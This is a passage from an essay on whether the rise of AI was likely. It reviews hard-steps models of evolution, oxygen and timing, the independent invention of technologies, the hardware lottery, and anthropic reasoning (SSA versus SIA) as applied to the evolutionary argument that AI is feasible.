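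The even spacing is weaker support for the model than it may look, for two reasons. First, some researchers require hard steps to be well spaced, so they may have left out candidates that spoil the pattern. Second, the model predicts equal gaps only on average. In any single history the gaps should usually be very uneven, like those between points dropped at random on a line. The longest gap between these five steps is only two to three times the shortest, so the steps are, if anything, more regular than the model predicts, although with so few gaps that could be chance.

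The main reason to think the five steps were improbable is that each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues describe three ways a probable step could also seem to have happened only once.

**Lost evidence.** A step may have happened several times, with only one of the resulting groups surviving. In 2006, the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij found that apparently unique innovations tend to be much older than repeated ones, as we would expect if time had destroyed the evidence of other cases. He also examined groups that independently evolved the same trait fairly recently, such as a shell tooth that some marine snails use to attack prey. Between half and three quarters of the groups with a fossil record had five species or fewer. Groups that small could easily die out without anyone knowing they had existed.

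*Paulinella*, a kind of amoeba, shows how this could happen. Plants and most algae inherited the ability to photosynthesise from a cell that took in a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought that this had happened only once. But an ancestor of *Paulinella* separately took in another bacterium between 90 and 140 million years ago, and that bacterium's descendants now photosynthesise inside it. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not have recognised a second origin from their fossils.

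*Paulinella* shows how little we can conclude from not finding a second case in very old rocks. It doesn't show that complex cells are easy to evolve, because it already had a complex cell when it took in its bacterium.

**Exclusion by the first comer.** The first organisms to fill a niche may have kept others from evolving to fill it, as humans may have done with intelligence. Bacteria, for example, have evolved two very different ways of getting energy from light. One uses light more efficiently and the other uses protein more efficiently, so both can survive, but each may prevent newcomers from evolving the same method. The first bacteria to produce oxygen may also have excluded rivals in this way. The explanation is less convincing for complex cells, and two biologists have called it "ecologically naive" to assume that the ancestors of today's complex cells drove similar cells to extinction.

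An innovation's effects can destroy the conditions it needed to arise, so that it can't happen again. Life probably began in surroundings without oxygen. Photosynthesis later added oxygen to the air, which would now prevent life from starting the same way, although existing life can adapt to it.

These explanations weaken the argument from uniqueness, but they don't show that the steps were probable. An event that happened once because it was extremely unlikely would leave the same evidence as one that happened several times but left a trace only once.

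### Waiting for oxygen

To explain the dates, Mills and colleagues propose that Earth became suitable for each step in turn. Their best evidence concerns oxygen.

| Step | Oxygen needed, compared with today's level | When Earth's air reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Complex cells | 0.001–0.4% | By about 2.2 billion years ago |
| Animals | About 0.1–1% | Disputed |
| Humans | 53–59% | About 400 million years ago |
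| Open fires | About 88% | About 400 million years ago |

The figure for humans comes from the air at the highest permanent settlements. The figure for fire matters to premise 2 because a species that could not burn fuel would have great difficulty smelting metal or running an engine. By these figures, the air could not reliably support humans or their industry for the first 91% of Earth's history. If so, we appeared fairly soon after the air could support us.

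Oxygen can't explain the timing of the first two steps, since life and photosynthesis both began without it. Mills and colleagues suggest that life had to wait for oceans to form and for huge meteorite impacts to stop, and that photosynthesis may have had to wait for the seas to cool or for more dry land. Both proposals are less certain than the oxygen explanation for later steps. Some evidence puts the early oceans above 70°C, about the limit for photosynthetic bacteria, but in many climate models the oceans are far cooler.

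The account also leaves a version of Carter's coincidence unexplained. Oxygen reached roughly its present level about three quarters of the way through the habitable window, but chemistry and geology could have made this take a tenth as long, or ten times as long. Mills and colleagues reply that oxygen may build up faster on other planets than it did on Earth. But then most observers should live on those faster planets and have more time left than we do. If Earth was instead unusually fast, most planets would become uninhabitable before their air could support anything like us. Beings like us would then be rare for geological reasons, and premise 2 would be just as doubtful.

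Carter's conclusion can be avoided if the same process controls both the time life needs and the time it has. The astrophysicist Mario Livio proposed in 1999 that the build-up of ozone, which protects life on land from ultraviolet light, depends on the kind of star a planet orbits. If so, the two times might rise and fall together, and their similarity would need no further explanation. Carter may also have made too much of the coincidence, since two unrelated processes will sometimes take about the same time.

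### Hard steps with long delays

Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts that the planet changed slowly but thinks something unlikely had to start each change. He proposes that photosynthesis was one such event. Evidence suggests that bacteria were producing oxygen as early as 2.9 billion years ago, but the gas did not build up in the air until about 2.45 billion years ago because it kept reacting with other chemicals at Earth's surface.

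His other main candidate is the origin of complex cells. More than a billion years passed before these cells gave rise to large animals. Watson suggests that algae and fungi eventually spread onto land and broke down rock, which removed carbon dioxide from the air and cooled the planet, and that severe ice ages followed. The ice ages may have helped animals evolve by confining life to small, isolated refuges, where groups of cooperating cells could develop without non-cooperating cells from elsewhere invading them.

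Adding these delays reduces the estimated number of hard steps, because the planet's slow changes account for some of the time otherwise attributed to waiting for unlikely events. Subtracting 1.5 billion years for the two delays from the window of 5.6 billion leaves 4.1 billion. Two hard steps would then leave an average of 1.4 billion years remaining, and three would leave 1.0 billion. About 1.1 billion actually remain. Watson's calculation also gives two or three steps, down from the four he found in 2008.

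Watson agrees with Mills and colleagues that Earth needed billions of years to become suitable for us. They disagree about the narrower question of whether the biological events that began the changes were likely.

Watson adds that hard steps would explain why we see no sign of anyone else in the galaxy. Hanson calls whatever prevents civilisations from spreading through space the Great Filter, and *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) describes it as one or more stages that are extremely hard to pass. But the filter could also come after a species develops technology, for example if civilisations usually destroy themselves. Mills and colleagues also point out that astronomers have searched only a tiny part of the places and signals that might contain evidence. The lack of any sign so far is therefore at most weak support for hard steps.

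### What would settle it

Geologists could test the alternative by determining more precisely what conditions each step required and when they first existed on Earth. If animals appeared soon after there was enough oxygen for them, the delay was probably environmental, but if they appeared hundreds of millions of years later, something else must have delayed them. Estimates of ancient oxygen levels still differ so much that both remain possible. Evidence of a second, unrelated origin of life or of complex cells, in old rocks or in a living microbe, would be more decisive because it would show directly that the step wasn't extremely hard.

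Astronomers may be able to test the two accounts sooner, by studying the air of planets around other stars. If life is a hard step, few Earth-like planets should show any sign of it. Watson expects that we may find planets with simple life, but probably none with air as rich in oxygen as ours, or even as rich as Earth's was two billion years ago. Mills and colleagues predict that if there are no hard steps, many Earth-like planets should have oxygen, especially the older ones, and signs of technology should be common on those that are old enough.

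Finding many oxygen-rich planets would be strong evidence against Watson's view of photosynthesis. Their absence would be harder to interpret, because photosynthesis might evolve easily but still fail to fill the air with oxygen on planets with different rocks or volcanoes.

Small, dim stars called red dwarfs offer another test of the hard-steps model. They can last about a trillion years, roughly 200 times as long as Earth's habitable window. With only two hard steps, a planet that stayed habitable for that long would be 200², or 40,000, times as likely as Earth to produce intelligence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argue that if such planets were as suitable for life as Earth, we should expect to find ourselves on one. They therefore predict that something, perhaps violent flares from the star, makes these planets at least 10,000 times less suitable. If climate research showed that many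 of them were suitable for complex life, that would be strong evidence against the model.

We would learn little from these tests about the last step, from brains like a crow's to a species that builds up technology. A planet could have had oxygen and large animals for a billion years without any animal making a tool. Astronomers could test that step from a distance only by finding many such planets and searching them thoroughly for signs of technology.

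## From tools to computers: how far technology follows a predictable path

Premise 3 is that once a tool-making species existed, it was likely to build AI. We have only one such species to study. But for thousands of years people lived in regions with little or no contact with one another, and inventors have often worked without knowing about their rivals. Both kinds of separation provide some evidence about which inventions were likely and which depended on luck.

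### How technology builds up, and how it can stall

The path from stone flakes to computers depended on cumulative culture, but skills don't automatically improve from one generation to the next, because learners also make mistakes. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich modelled the balance between the two. In each generation, N people try to copy the most skilled person. Most of them fall short, typically by an amount α, but results vary by an amount that depends on β, so a few learners do better than their teacher. The next generation copies the best of them. Average skill then changes in each generation by

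−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying, and the second is the gain from having more learners, any of whom might surpass the teacher. If α is seven times β, a population needs about 600 people to keep a skill from declining. For a skill that is harder to copy, with α nine times β, the population needs about 4,550 people. A small population could therefore lose its difficult skills while keeping its simple ones.

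Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Only a few thousand people lived there when Europeans arrived. Archaeologists have found that Tasmanians stopped making bone tools and catching scaled fish between about 4,000 and 3,000 years ago, and Henrich argued that their population was too small to maintain such skills.

Other researchers dispute this. Tasmanians may have stopped fishing because seals and shellfish provided more food for less effort, and then had no need for fishing tools. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found that larger populations on Pacific islands had more kinds of fishing tools, which fits Henrich's model. But in 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that the archaeological and anthropological evidence as a whole doesn't show that population size drives technological complexity. Neither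 account supports the idea that technology always advances, because in both the Tasmanians lost skills, whether or not those skills were still useful.

### New technologies from old ones

In *Where Darwin doesn't fit* (2009), the economist W. Brian Arthur argues that new technologies arise mainly as combinations of existing ones. GPS, for example, combines satellites, computer chips, radio equipment and atomic clocks. Small changes can improve an existing technology such as the helicopter, but they can't turn a piston engine into a jet engine. Some inventions also exploit a newly discovered phenomenon. Radar uses the fact that metal objects reflect radio waves, but engineers still needed existing radio transmitters and receivers to build it.

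Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak tested the idea in a simulation. Their program started with one simple logic circuit and wired copies together at random. Any circuit that performed a function on their list of useful ones became a part for building others. After about a quarter of a million steps, the program had produced an 8-bit adder, the basis of a simple calculator. When Arthur and Polak removed the simpler functions from the list, the complicated circuits never appeared.

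If real technology works the same way, a species could reach computers only if it also wanted the things that come before them. But Arthur and Polak wrote the list themselves, so we can't tell from the simulation whether most societies would want those things.

*Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) found similar patterns in US patents from 1790 to 2010. The patent office labels the new features of each invention with codes for the technologies involved, and 77% of the patents had at least two codes. The introduction of new codes slowed sharply after about 1870, but new combinations kept appearing at a steady rate, in about 60% of patents. Because the codes cover only new features, they don't capture everything that went into an invention.

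About 161,000 codes can form some 13 billion pairs and about 700 trillion groups of three, whereas the office had granted fewer than ten million patents. Two inventors choosing combinations at random would almost never choose the same one. When inventors do arrive at the same design, something must have narrowed the search, such as a shared problem, shared training or the fact that few designs work.

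Technology also differs from biological evolution in that engineers usually look for a solution to a particular problem, whereas mutations occur without regard to what an organism needs. Engineers can therefore keep working on a machine through years in which it is useless, but natural selection can't preserve a feature because it will be useful later. This makes technology more predictable if people keep wanting the same things, and less predictable if they don't.

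Designs also pass easily between lineages. Turney notes that a cultural product can have more than two parents. A phone maker, for example, can borrow from cameras, radios and computers at once. Arthur considers such combination rare in biology, though bacteria exchange genes. In a talk reported by the Stellenbosch Institute for Advanced Study (STIAS, 2019), he softened the contrast, describing biology's major transitions as mostly combinations too.

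Finally, people can revive designs that nobody has used for generations. In 1991 the Science Museum in London completed a calculating machine from drawings the English mathematician Charles Babbage made in the 1840s. Written records like these make technological losses easier to reverse than extinctions, but they couldn't have helped the Tasmanians, who had no writing.

### Farming and writing in separate regions

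In *What Technology Wants*, Kevin Kelly argues that technology follows a nearly inevitable path. He says that physical constraints on what can work, accidents of history, and people's choices all shape technology, but that the constraints are strong enough to fix the general forms technologies take and roughly the order in which they appear. As evidence, he cites inventions that people made independently, both on separate continents and within the same scientific community.

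Inventions that appeared on separate continents are better evidence. People began farming independently in at least half a dozen regions, including the Middle East, China, New Guinea, Mexico, the Andes and eastern North America. A farmer in New Guinea can't have copied one in Mexico, so farming can't have depended on one person's idea. People also invented writing independently at least three times, in Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica (Mexico and its southern neighbours). Egypt may be a fourth case, although the Egyptians may have got the idea from Mesopotamia.

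These cases still shared some conditions. *Homo sapiens* had existed for roughly 300,000 years before anyone farmed, and then people in all these regions started within about 7,000 years of one another. In 2001 Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued that the climate of the last ice age was too dry and unstable for farming, and that the air had too little carbon dioxide. If so, farming was likely once the climate improved, but a tool-making species on a planet without long periods of stable climate might never farm. All the farmers were also human, and another species might not have wanted to settle down.

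*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) takes the argument much further than Kelly. It claims that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and way, whatever anyone chooses. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate jobs, hosts the essay on its website and uses it to recruit engineers. The essay's main example is the Spanish conquest of Mexico in 1519. The Spanish and the Aztecs had been separated for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, cities laid out in grids, tax officials and professional armies.

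The resemblance is real, but the example leaves out important differences. Mesoamericans put wheels on small clay figures but didn't build carts, perhaps because they had no large animals to pull them. Nobody in the Americas smelted iron before Europeans arrived. The Inca governed millions of people without a conventional script, keeping records on knotted cords. Spain is also not an independent case from China or India, because it inherited or imported much of its technology from elsewhere in Eurasia, including the numeral zero. The example therefore compares two large connected regions, only one of which had developed guns, printing and mechanical clocks by 1519.

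Independent invention is thus much stronger evidence for the early part of the path from tools to computers than for the later part. Contact between the continents ended their separate development, so nobody can know what people in the Americas would have invented on their own.

### An industrial revolution that happened once

The next large step, industrialisation, happened only once. It began in Britain in the eighteenth century, and other countries adopted British machines and methods. Computer chips are hard to imagine without industry, so premise 3 depends heavily on how likely industrialisation was.

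Historians disagree about why industrialisation began in Britain. Robert Allen argues that Britain's high wages and cheap coal made it profitable to replace workers with machines that wouldn't have paid elsewhere. The first practical steam engines, for instance, burned so much fuel that they were mainly useful for pumping water out of coal mines, where fuel cost almost nothing. Kenneth Pomeranz argues that the richest part of China was about as prosperous as England until the mid-eighteenth century, and that England pulled ahead because of conveniently located coal and land in the Americas. Joel Mokyr gives more weight to a European culture in which scholars and craftsmen shared useful knowledge. In Mokyr's explanation, industrialisation depended on ideas that could in principle have spread anywhere, while in Allen's and Pomeranz's it depended more on local prices and geography.

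Industry began only once, but that doesn't show it was improbable. Britain's success gave other countries a reason to copy its engines instead of inventing their own, just as the first tool-making species may have kept others from evolving. The roughly 10,000 years between the start of farming and industry don't settle the question either. If, for illustration, the world's farming societies together had a 5% chance of industrialising in any thousand years, they had about a 40% chance of doing so within 10,000 years and a 99% chance within 100,000. A step that is unlikely in any one period can become almost certain if a species survives long enough and keeps getting new chances.

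### What simultaneous inventions show

The other evidence for inevitability comes from inventors who had the same idea at about the same time. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of a very similar design the same day. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to produce aluminium. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases in 1922. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that inventions don't depend on any single inventor and are inevitable once the preconditions are in place.

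The sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, adds a second condition. He suggests that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. He also argued that discoveries made only once are the exception that needs explaining. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes his description of this hypothesis as "apparently incorrigible". It is hard to refute because researchers who might have made a discovery independently usually stop trying once someone else has published it.

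Bell and Gray could draw on the same electrical science, and both lived in a country where telegraph companies wanted improvements. Merton recognises that scientists who work far apart are often responding to the same social and intellectual influences. Simultaneous discoveries therefore show that one inventor could replace another within a scientific community, but not that another civilisation would have developed the same science.

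Duplicate discoveries can also occur even when many other discoveries are missed. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed treating discoveries as chance events. If 1,000 blindfolded people each grab at one of 1,000 apples on a tree, each apple gets one hand on average. The number of hands per apple follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of exactly k hands is e⁻¹/k!.

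| People who grab the apple | Apples, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 368 |
| One | 368 |
| Two | 184 |
| Three or more | 80 |

If each of the apples stands for a possible discovery, people make 26% of the discoveries more than once and miss 37% altogether. About 42% of the discoveries people do make have more than one discoverer, so someone who looked only at these might wrongly conclude that people miss hardly any.

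The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton compared this model with Merton's list and Ogburn and Thomas's list. According to *Abstracts 1-199*, Simonton's summaries of his papers, the model accounted for almost all the variation in how many discoverers each item had. He concluded that chance matters so much that neither social forces nor individual genius alone can explain the pattern.

More recent data fit the model less well. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) examined Merton's list, a larger list by Simonton, a database of protein structures and 12,564 influential papers. In all four, a few discoveries had far more independent discoverers than a Poisson distribution predicts. For the influential papers, they treated two papers as versions of the same breakthrough if both displaced the same earlier work, as when Alonzo Church and Alan Turing separately recast Kurt Gödel's results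 about the limits of mathematics. This test is rough, and *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) warns that one missing citation can move the index the test relies on from its lowest value to its highest.

Li and colleagues still conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable, but their data can't establish this because the four collections include only discoveries that someone made. Two models can predict the same number of duplicates but completely different numbers of discoveries that nobody made. We therefore need another way to estimate how often someone else would have made a discovery if the original discoverer hadn't.

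Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* tries to estimate the rate of independent discovery by looking at whole fields instead of lists of famous cases. In structural biology, about 2.9% of proteins had more than one team independently working out their structure. A 1966 survey of scientists implies a similar rate. If an abandoned idea has a 2 to 3% chance each year of being published by someone else, the chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years is 54 to 67%. But important problems attract more people, and if the yearly chance is 10%, the chance that nobody publishes the idea within 20 years falls to 12%.

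Clancy also describes what happened when politics divided scientists. During the First World War, researchers on opposing sides cited each other much less, and their research topics became less similar. After the Cold War, an American mathematician got help from a Soviet colleague with a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years. Clancy infers that science's central discoveries are robust but its more peripheral ones are not, and that the ideas most likely to be missed are those whose importance becomes clear only later.

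The delay matters less for premise 3 than for individual careers. At a 2 to 3% chance per year, even a neglected discovery has an 87 to 95% chance of being made within a century, which is very short compared with the history of our species.

### Chance in the history of AI

Several of the inventions behind AI were made separately by more than one inventor. The German engineer Konrad Zuse completed a programmable computer in 1941, with little knowledge of related work in Britain and the United States. Two German physicists working in Paris built a transistor in 1948, months after Bell Labs in the United States built the first. War or secrecy kept these inventors apart, though they had learned the same physics.

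Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, also had several inventors. It works backwards from an error in the network's output to calculate how much each connection contributed, then adjusts the connections to reduce the error. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) counts three separate inventions between the 1960s and the 1980s. If any one of the inventors had chosen another career, we would probably still have the method.

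Hooker argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. She calls this the "hardware lottery". A sound method can also fail for lack of suitable hardware. Babbage designed a general-purpose computer in 1837 but couldn't complete it, partly because precise enough components were hard to make, and others had to rediscover its principles a century later.

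Neural networks nearly lost too. Training them requires huge numbers of simple multiplications that a machine can do at the same time, but ordinary processors ran instructions largely one after another. Companies built specialised machines in the 1980s and 1990s, but many suited other kinds of AI, and the neural network chips had too few customers to pay for their development. The popular AI programming languages, LISP and Prolog, also suited the rival approach of writing explicit rules.

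The solution came from graphics chips, or GPUs, which were developed for video games and perform many simple calculations in parallel to draw images. In the 2000s researchers began using them to train neural networks. Hooker notes that in 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats, and that a year later researchers did the same task with two ordinary cores and four GPUs.

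Without video games, progress in AI would probably have been delayed by decades at most. If GPUs made training between 10 and 100 times cheaper, and the cost of ordinary computing halved every two years, ordinary processors would have caught up in about 7 to 13 years. The delay might have been longer, because progress in ordinary processors was slowing by then, or shorter, because film studios and scientists also needed parallel computing.

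Barnett and colleagues argue that technologies appear soon after they become possible. They estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained the model soon after, in 2022. This shows that a company will quickly use powerful chips when it expects them to be valuable. Backpropagation looks like a counterexample because it took four decades to succeed widely. Barnett and colleagues could reply that neural networks weren't really possible until suitable chips existed, but the same reasoning could explain any delay as a missing prerequisite.

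Their critics object to the stronger claim that choices make no difference. The Cosmos Institute calls the doctrine "technocalvinism" and points out that people have steered technologies before. *human agency at stake* reports another critic's view that technological paths tend to diverge, even if each step has a cause. Neither objection weakens the expectation that some kind of AI would eventually appear.

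That expectation is reasonable for a species that has already industrialised, because it has many uses for calculation and several possible ways to automate it, and its engineers can return to an idea that failed the first time. The expectation is less secure for a species that has only reached farming and writing, because there is little evidence on industrialisation. The path of a species that has just begun to improve its stone tools also depends on population, climate and what its members want.

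It was much less predictable that AI would appear in the early twenty-first century as neural networks trained on enormous amounts of human writing. This depended on cheap graphics chips and on billions of people putting text online. With different chips, programmers might have spent longer on systems built from explicit rules, which work differently and may pose different risks.

Current hardware may make the next steps just as dependent on earlier ones. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips designed for transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, could cause developers to neglect designs that might prove better. Hooker notes that one alternative, the capsule network, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on the specialised chips that most researchers use. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) adds that researchers can also influence hardware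 by writing software that creates a market for new kinds of chips. But Hooker estimates that a new chip costs 30 to 80 million dollars and takes two to three years to develop, so testing an unfashionable idea requires a wealthy backer.

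## What evolution's success says about the difficulty of building AI

An industrial species would probably keep trying to automate thought, but it might fail, as people did when they tried for centuries to build perpetual motion machines. One reason to expect a better result with AI is that evolution has already produced intelligence, and did so without foresight or understanding. Engineers have some of both, so they should be able to produce it too.

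### The argument and its two versions

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) compared AI to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and a few decades after the first successes, aircraft far outperformed these animals. Moravec drew the general rule that if something evolved, designing an equally good version can't be impossibly difficult.

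Moravec thought AI mainly lacked computing power, just as early aircraft had lacked engine power. He estimated that human vision performs about 10,000 simple operations, such as picking out edges, on a million-pixel image each second. The PDP-10, then the standard computer in AI research, took at least 160 seconds to perform one. The brain was therefore about 1.6 million times as fast as the PDP-10, or about 100,000 times if a computer could skip some of the work. Moravec believed electronics could close a millionfold gap in ten years.

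*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), apparently by the AI pioneer John McCarthy, doubted that a lack of computing power was the obstacle to AI. It suggested that existing ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times as much computing power, and that the computers of 1976 might already be fast enough if someone knew how to program them.

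The philosopher David Chalmers later gave the argument a more careful form in *The Singularity* (2010). He reasons that evolution produced human-level intelligence without miracles, so people can probably produce it too "before long", by which he means within centuries. He sets aside disasters and decisions not to build AI, so his conclusion is about what people will be able to do. He also notes that the argument could fail because evolution might have needed a history too complex to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. Because of these worries, he gives the argument a secondary role in *The Singularity: A Reply* and relies more on the prospect of simulating a human brain in detail.

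Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two versions of the argument. Both assume that producing human intelligence can't have been extremely hard for evolution, because evolution did it. The argument from problem difficulty adds that engineers won't find it extremely hard either, whatever method they use. The argument from evolutionary algorithms adds instead that computers will soon be fast enough to rerun the process, by varying a population of programs and repeatedly selecting the most intelligent.

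### Why our own existence proves little

Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* compares intelligence with sonar. Bats and dolphins have sonar, and if it were extremely hard to evolve, we would probably live on a planet without it. We can't reason the same way about intelligence, because nobody lives on a planet where intelligence never evolved.

Shulman and Bostrom consider two extreme hypotheses. On the first, intelligence is not hard to evolve, and most planets with life produce it. On the second, it takes so much luck that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces it. Under either hypothesis, every civilisation would find that intelligence had evolved on its own planet. Whether our existence as observers favours one of them depends on how we should reason from it.

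They explain the two main answers with a coin toss. Suppose God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know all this and wake up in one of the rooms, unable to see the others. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of the observers in your reference class, which here means everyone God created. Before you learn your room number, heads has a probability of 50%, because everyone would be in your position whichever way the coin landed. Then you learn that your room is one of the first ten. This was certain if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1% chance if it landed tails, because ten of the thousand people would be in those rooms. Heads is now 100 times as likely as tails, so its probability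 is 100/101, or about 99%.

Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Shulman and Bostrom treat it as an addition to SSA. Tails creates 100 times as many people, so before you learn your room number, tails has a probability of 100/101. Learning that you have a low number favours heads by a factor of 100, which exactly cancels the earlier advantage of tails.

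| Rule | Chance of heads before learning your room number | Chance of heads after learning it is 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA alone | 50% | 99% |
| SSA with SIA | 1% | 50% |

Shulman gives an example that makes SIA seem natural. A radio show tosses a coin and calls one random number from the phone directory if the coin lands heads, or 100 if it lands tails. If your phone rings, you should think tails much more likely, because tails gave you 100 times the chance of a call. SIA treats existing like getting the call.

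### What each rule implies about evolution

If we start out undecided between the two hypotheses about intelligence, SIA makes the easy one 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the hard one, because the easy one predicts that many times more planets with observers like us. Ordinary evidence is too weak to outweigh this. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if fossils and genetics alone made the hard hypothesis a trillion trillion times as probable as the easy one, someone who accepted SIA should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't that hard to evolve.

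However, SIA doesn't imply that intelligence evolves as easily as possible, because it counts only observers whose evidence matches ours. We evolved when Earth was already 4.5 billion years old. If intelligence usually appeared quickly, few civilisations would arise on planets that old. We also see no aliens, and if they were common, they might have settled on Earth before we evolved. These facts seem to favour the view that intelligence is moderately hard to evolve, or that some barrier stops civilisations from spreading after they arise.

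The galaxy we see could also be part of a simulation, in which case its emptiness would be weak evidence about how common civilisations are. SIA strongly favours the idea that we are in a simulation if advanced civilisations can run enormous numbers of them containing conscious people like us. Shulman and Bostrom find that, even then, SIA makes it negligibly likely that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve. The simulation hypothesis would also be separate evidence that AI is feasible, since advanced AI would make it easier to create very large simulated populations.

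SSA gives a very different result. If your reference class is all evolved intelligent beings, then on both hypotheses everyone in it comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. Your existence therefore favours neither hypothesis, and your probabilities stay the same.

To learn more under SSA, you need evidence that could have differed between civilisations. For example, suppose you are undecided whether 1% or 100% of planets with observers also have animals that use echolocation. Finding such animals on Earth makes the 100% hypothesis 100 times as likely as the 1% hypothesis. The cleverness of crows and octopuses is the same kind of evidence about intelligence.

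The timing of evolution is also evidence under SSA. The hard-steps model predicts average gaps of roughly a billion years between Earth's hard steps, so two of them within the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees would be a remarkable coincidence. Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one hard step occurred in that period.

SSA thus gives the argument for AI moderate support where SIA gives it overwhelming support.

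### Objections to the two rules

Many people find SIA too powerful. In a well-known example of Bostrom's, physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between two equally plausible theories, one of which predicts a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher who accepts SIA could tell them that the experiment is unnecessary, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely to be true.

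Infinity makes the problem worse. If you give any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like you, SIA raises it to 100%. A commenter on a LessWrong post about the paper blames this on careless use of infinity rather than on SIA. That may be right, but cosmologists take infinite universes seriously, so a defender of SIA still needs a way to handle them.

The comparison with the phone call is also open to doubt. You existed before the radio show and could have learned that nobody had called you. But you weren't around beforehand to find out whether God would create you, so it isn't obvious that existing should count as luck.

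Shulman mentions collective betting as one motive for accepting SIA. Suppose everyone in the coin example bets a dollar on tails at even odds before learning their room number. If the coin lands heads, ten people lose a dollar each, and if it lands tails, a thousand people win a dollar each. Betting on tails is therefore the better policy for the group. But a critic can accept this and still deny that each person should believe the coin landed tails, since the group's advantage comes from more people collecting on the same toss.

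SSA's main weakness is that it has no rule for choosing the reference class. Suppose you include only people who have learned that they are in one of the first ten rooms. Everyone in that class has the same evidence as you, whichever way the coin landed, so the probability of heads stays at 50% instead of rising to 99%.

SSA also leads to the Doomsday Argument, which treats your place in human history like a room number. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far. If humanity is going to spread through the galaxy and number in the quadrillions, you are among the very first people, which is unlikely under SSA. SSA therefore shifts probability towards humanity dying out fairly soon. SIA cancels this shift, as it does in the coin example, and several philosophers developed it for this reason.

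Both rules have consequences that are hard to accept, so the case for AI would be stronger if it didn't depend on choosing between them.

### Which steps engineers have to repeat

Engineers can skip much of what evolution had to do. Computers run on electricity, so engineers don't have to reinvent the chemistry that powers cells. Shulman points out that AI developers don't have to design multicellular life either. If the origin of life was a hard step, tool-making species are rare, but their rarity has little bearing on how hard it is for such a species to build AI.

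This improves the odds for engineers. In the earlier example, the evidence from clever animals left three equally likely possibilities: an easy path, a hard step before nervous systems, or a hard step after crow-like brains. A hard step before nervous systems need not hinder engineers, so they have a two-in-three chance of facing no extremely hard step. If we count the absence of other technological species as evidence of a hard step after crow-like brains, that chance falls to one half.

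These figures depend on the assumption that the first nervous systems involved no stroke of luck that engineers would have to repeat. Engineers at least have working brains to study. Models of individual neurons already predict how those neurons behave well, though Shulman and Bostrom caution that such models might still miss something important.

Apparently steady progress could also include a hard step. *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes a hypothetical mind with two connected parts. Natural selection can easily improve one of them. The other does most of the difficult work, but at first exists only in a crude version that is good enough for an ape. By luck, a far better version then replaces it in a single lineage. Brains would have improved gradually for hundreds of millions of years, even though the last improvement was almost impossible. AI developers in the same position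 might match the abilities of apes and then get stuck.

Intelligence might be hard to design even if it was easy to evolve. Shulman argues that evolution's success puts an upper limit on how hard it is to design, because people can plan and use theory, while evolution mostly explores small changes near what already exists. People have mastered fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, none of which evolved in any animal. But evolution has had far more time and far larger populations. Nobody has built a living cell from simple chemicals, though cells have existed for billions of years. Moravec's rule that people can eventually match whatever evolved may be right, but it doesn't predict how long they will take.

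Shulman and Bostrom concede that this step needs evidence from outside biology, such as the record of AI research. They also point out that someone who is optimistic enough about engineers doesn't need the evolutionary argument, because engineers that capable could solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution. The argument is therefore most useful to people who think engineers can improve on blind search, but only by a limited amount.

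### Rerunning evolution on a computer

The argument from evolutionary algorithms relies on a claim about computing power rather than on confidence in engineers, so we can check it with arithmetic. Shulman and Bostrom assume that the important discoveries took place in nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. They count neurons rather than animals because a computer has to run each artificial creature's brain to test its intelligence, and this testing usually takes more computing power than any other part of artificial evolution.

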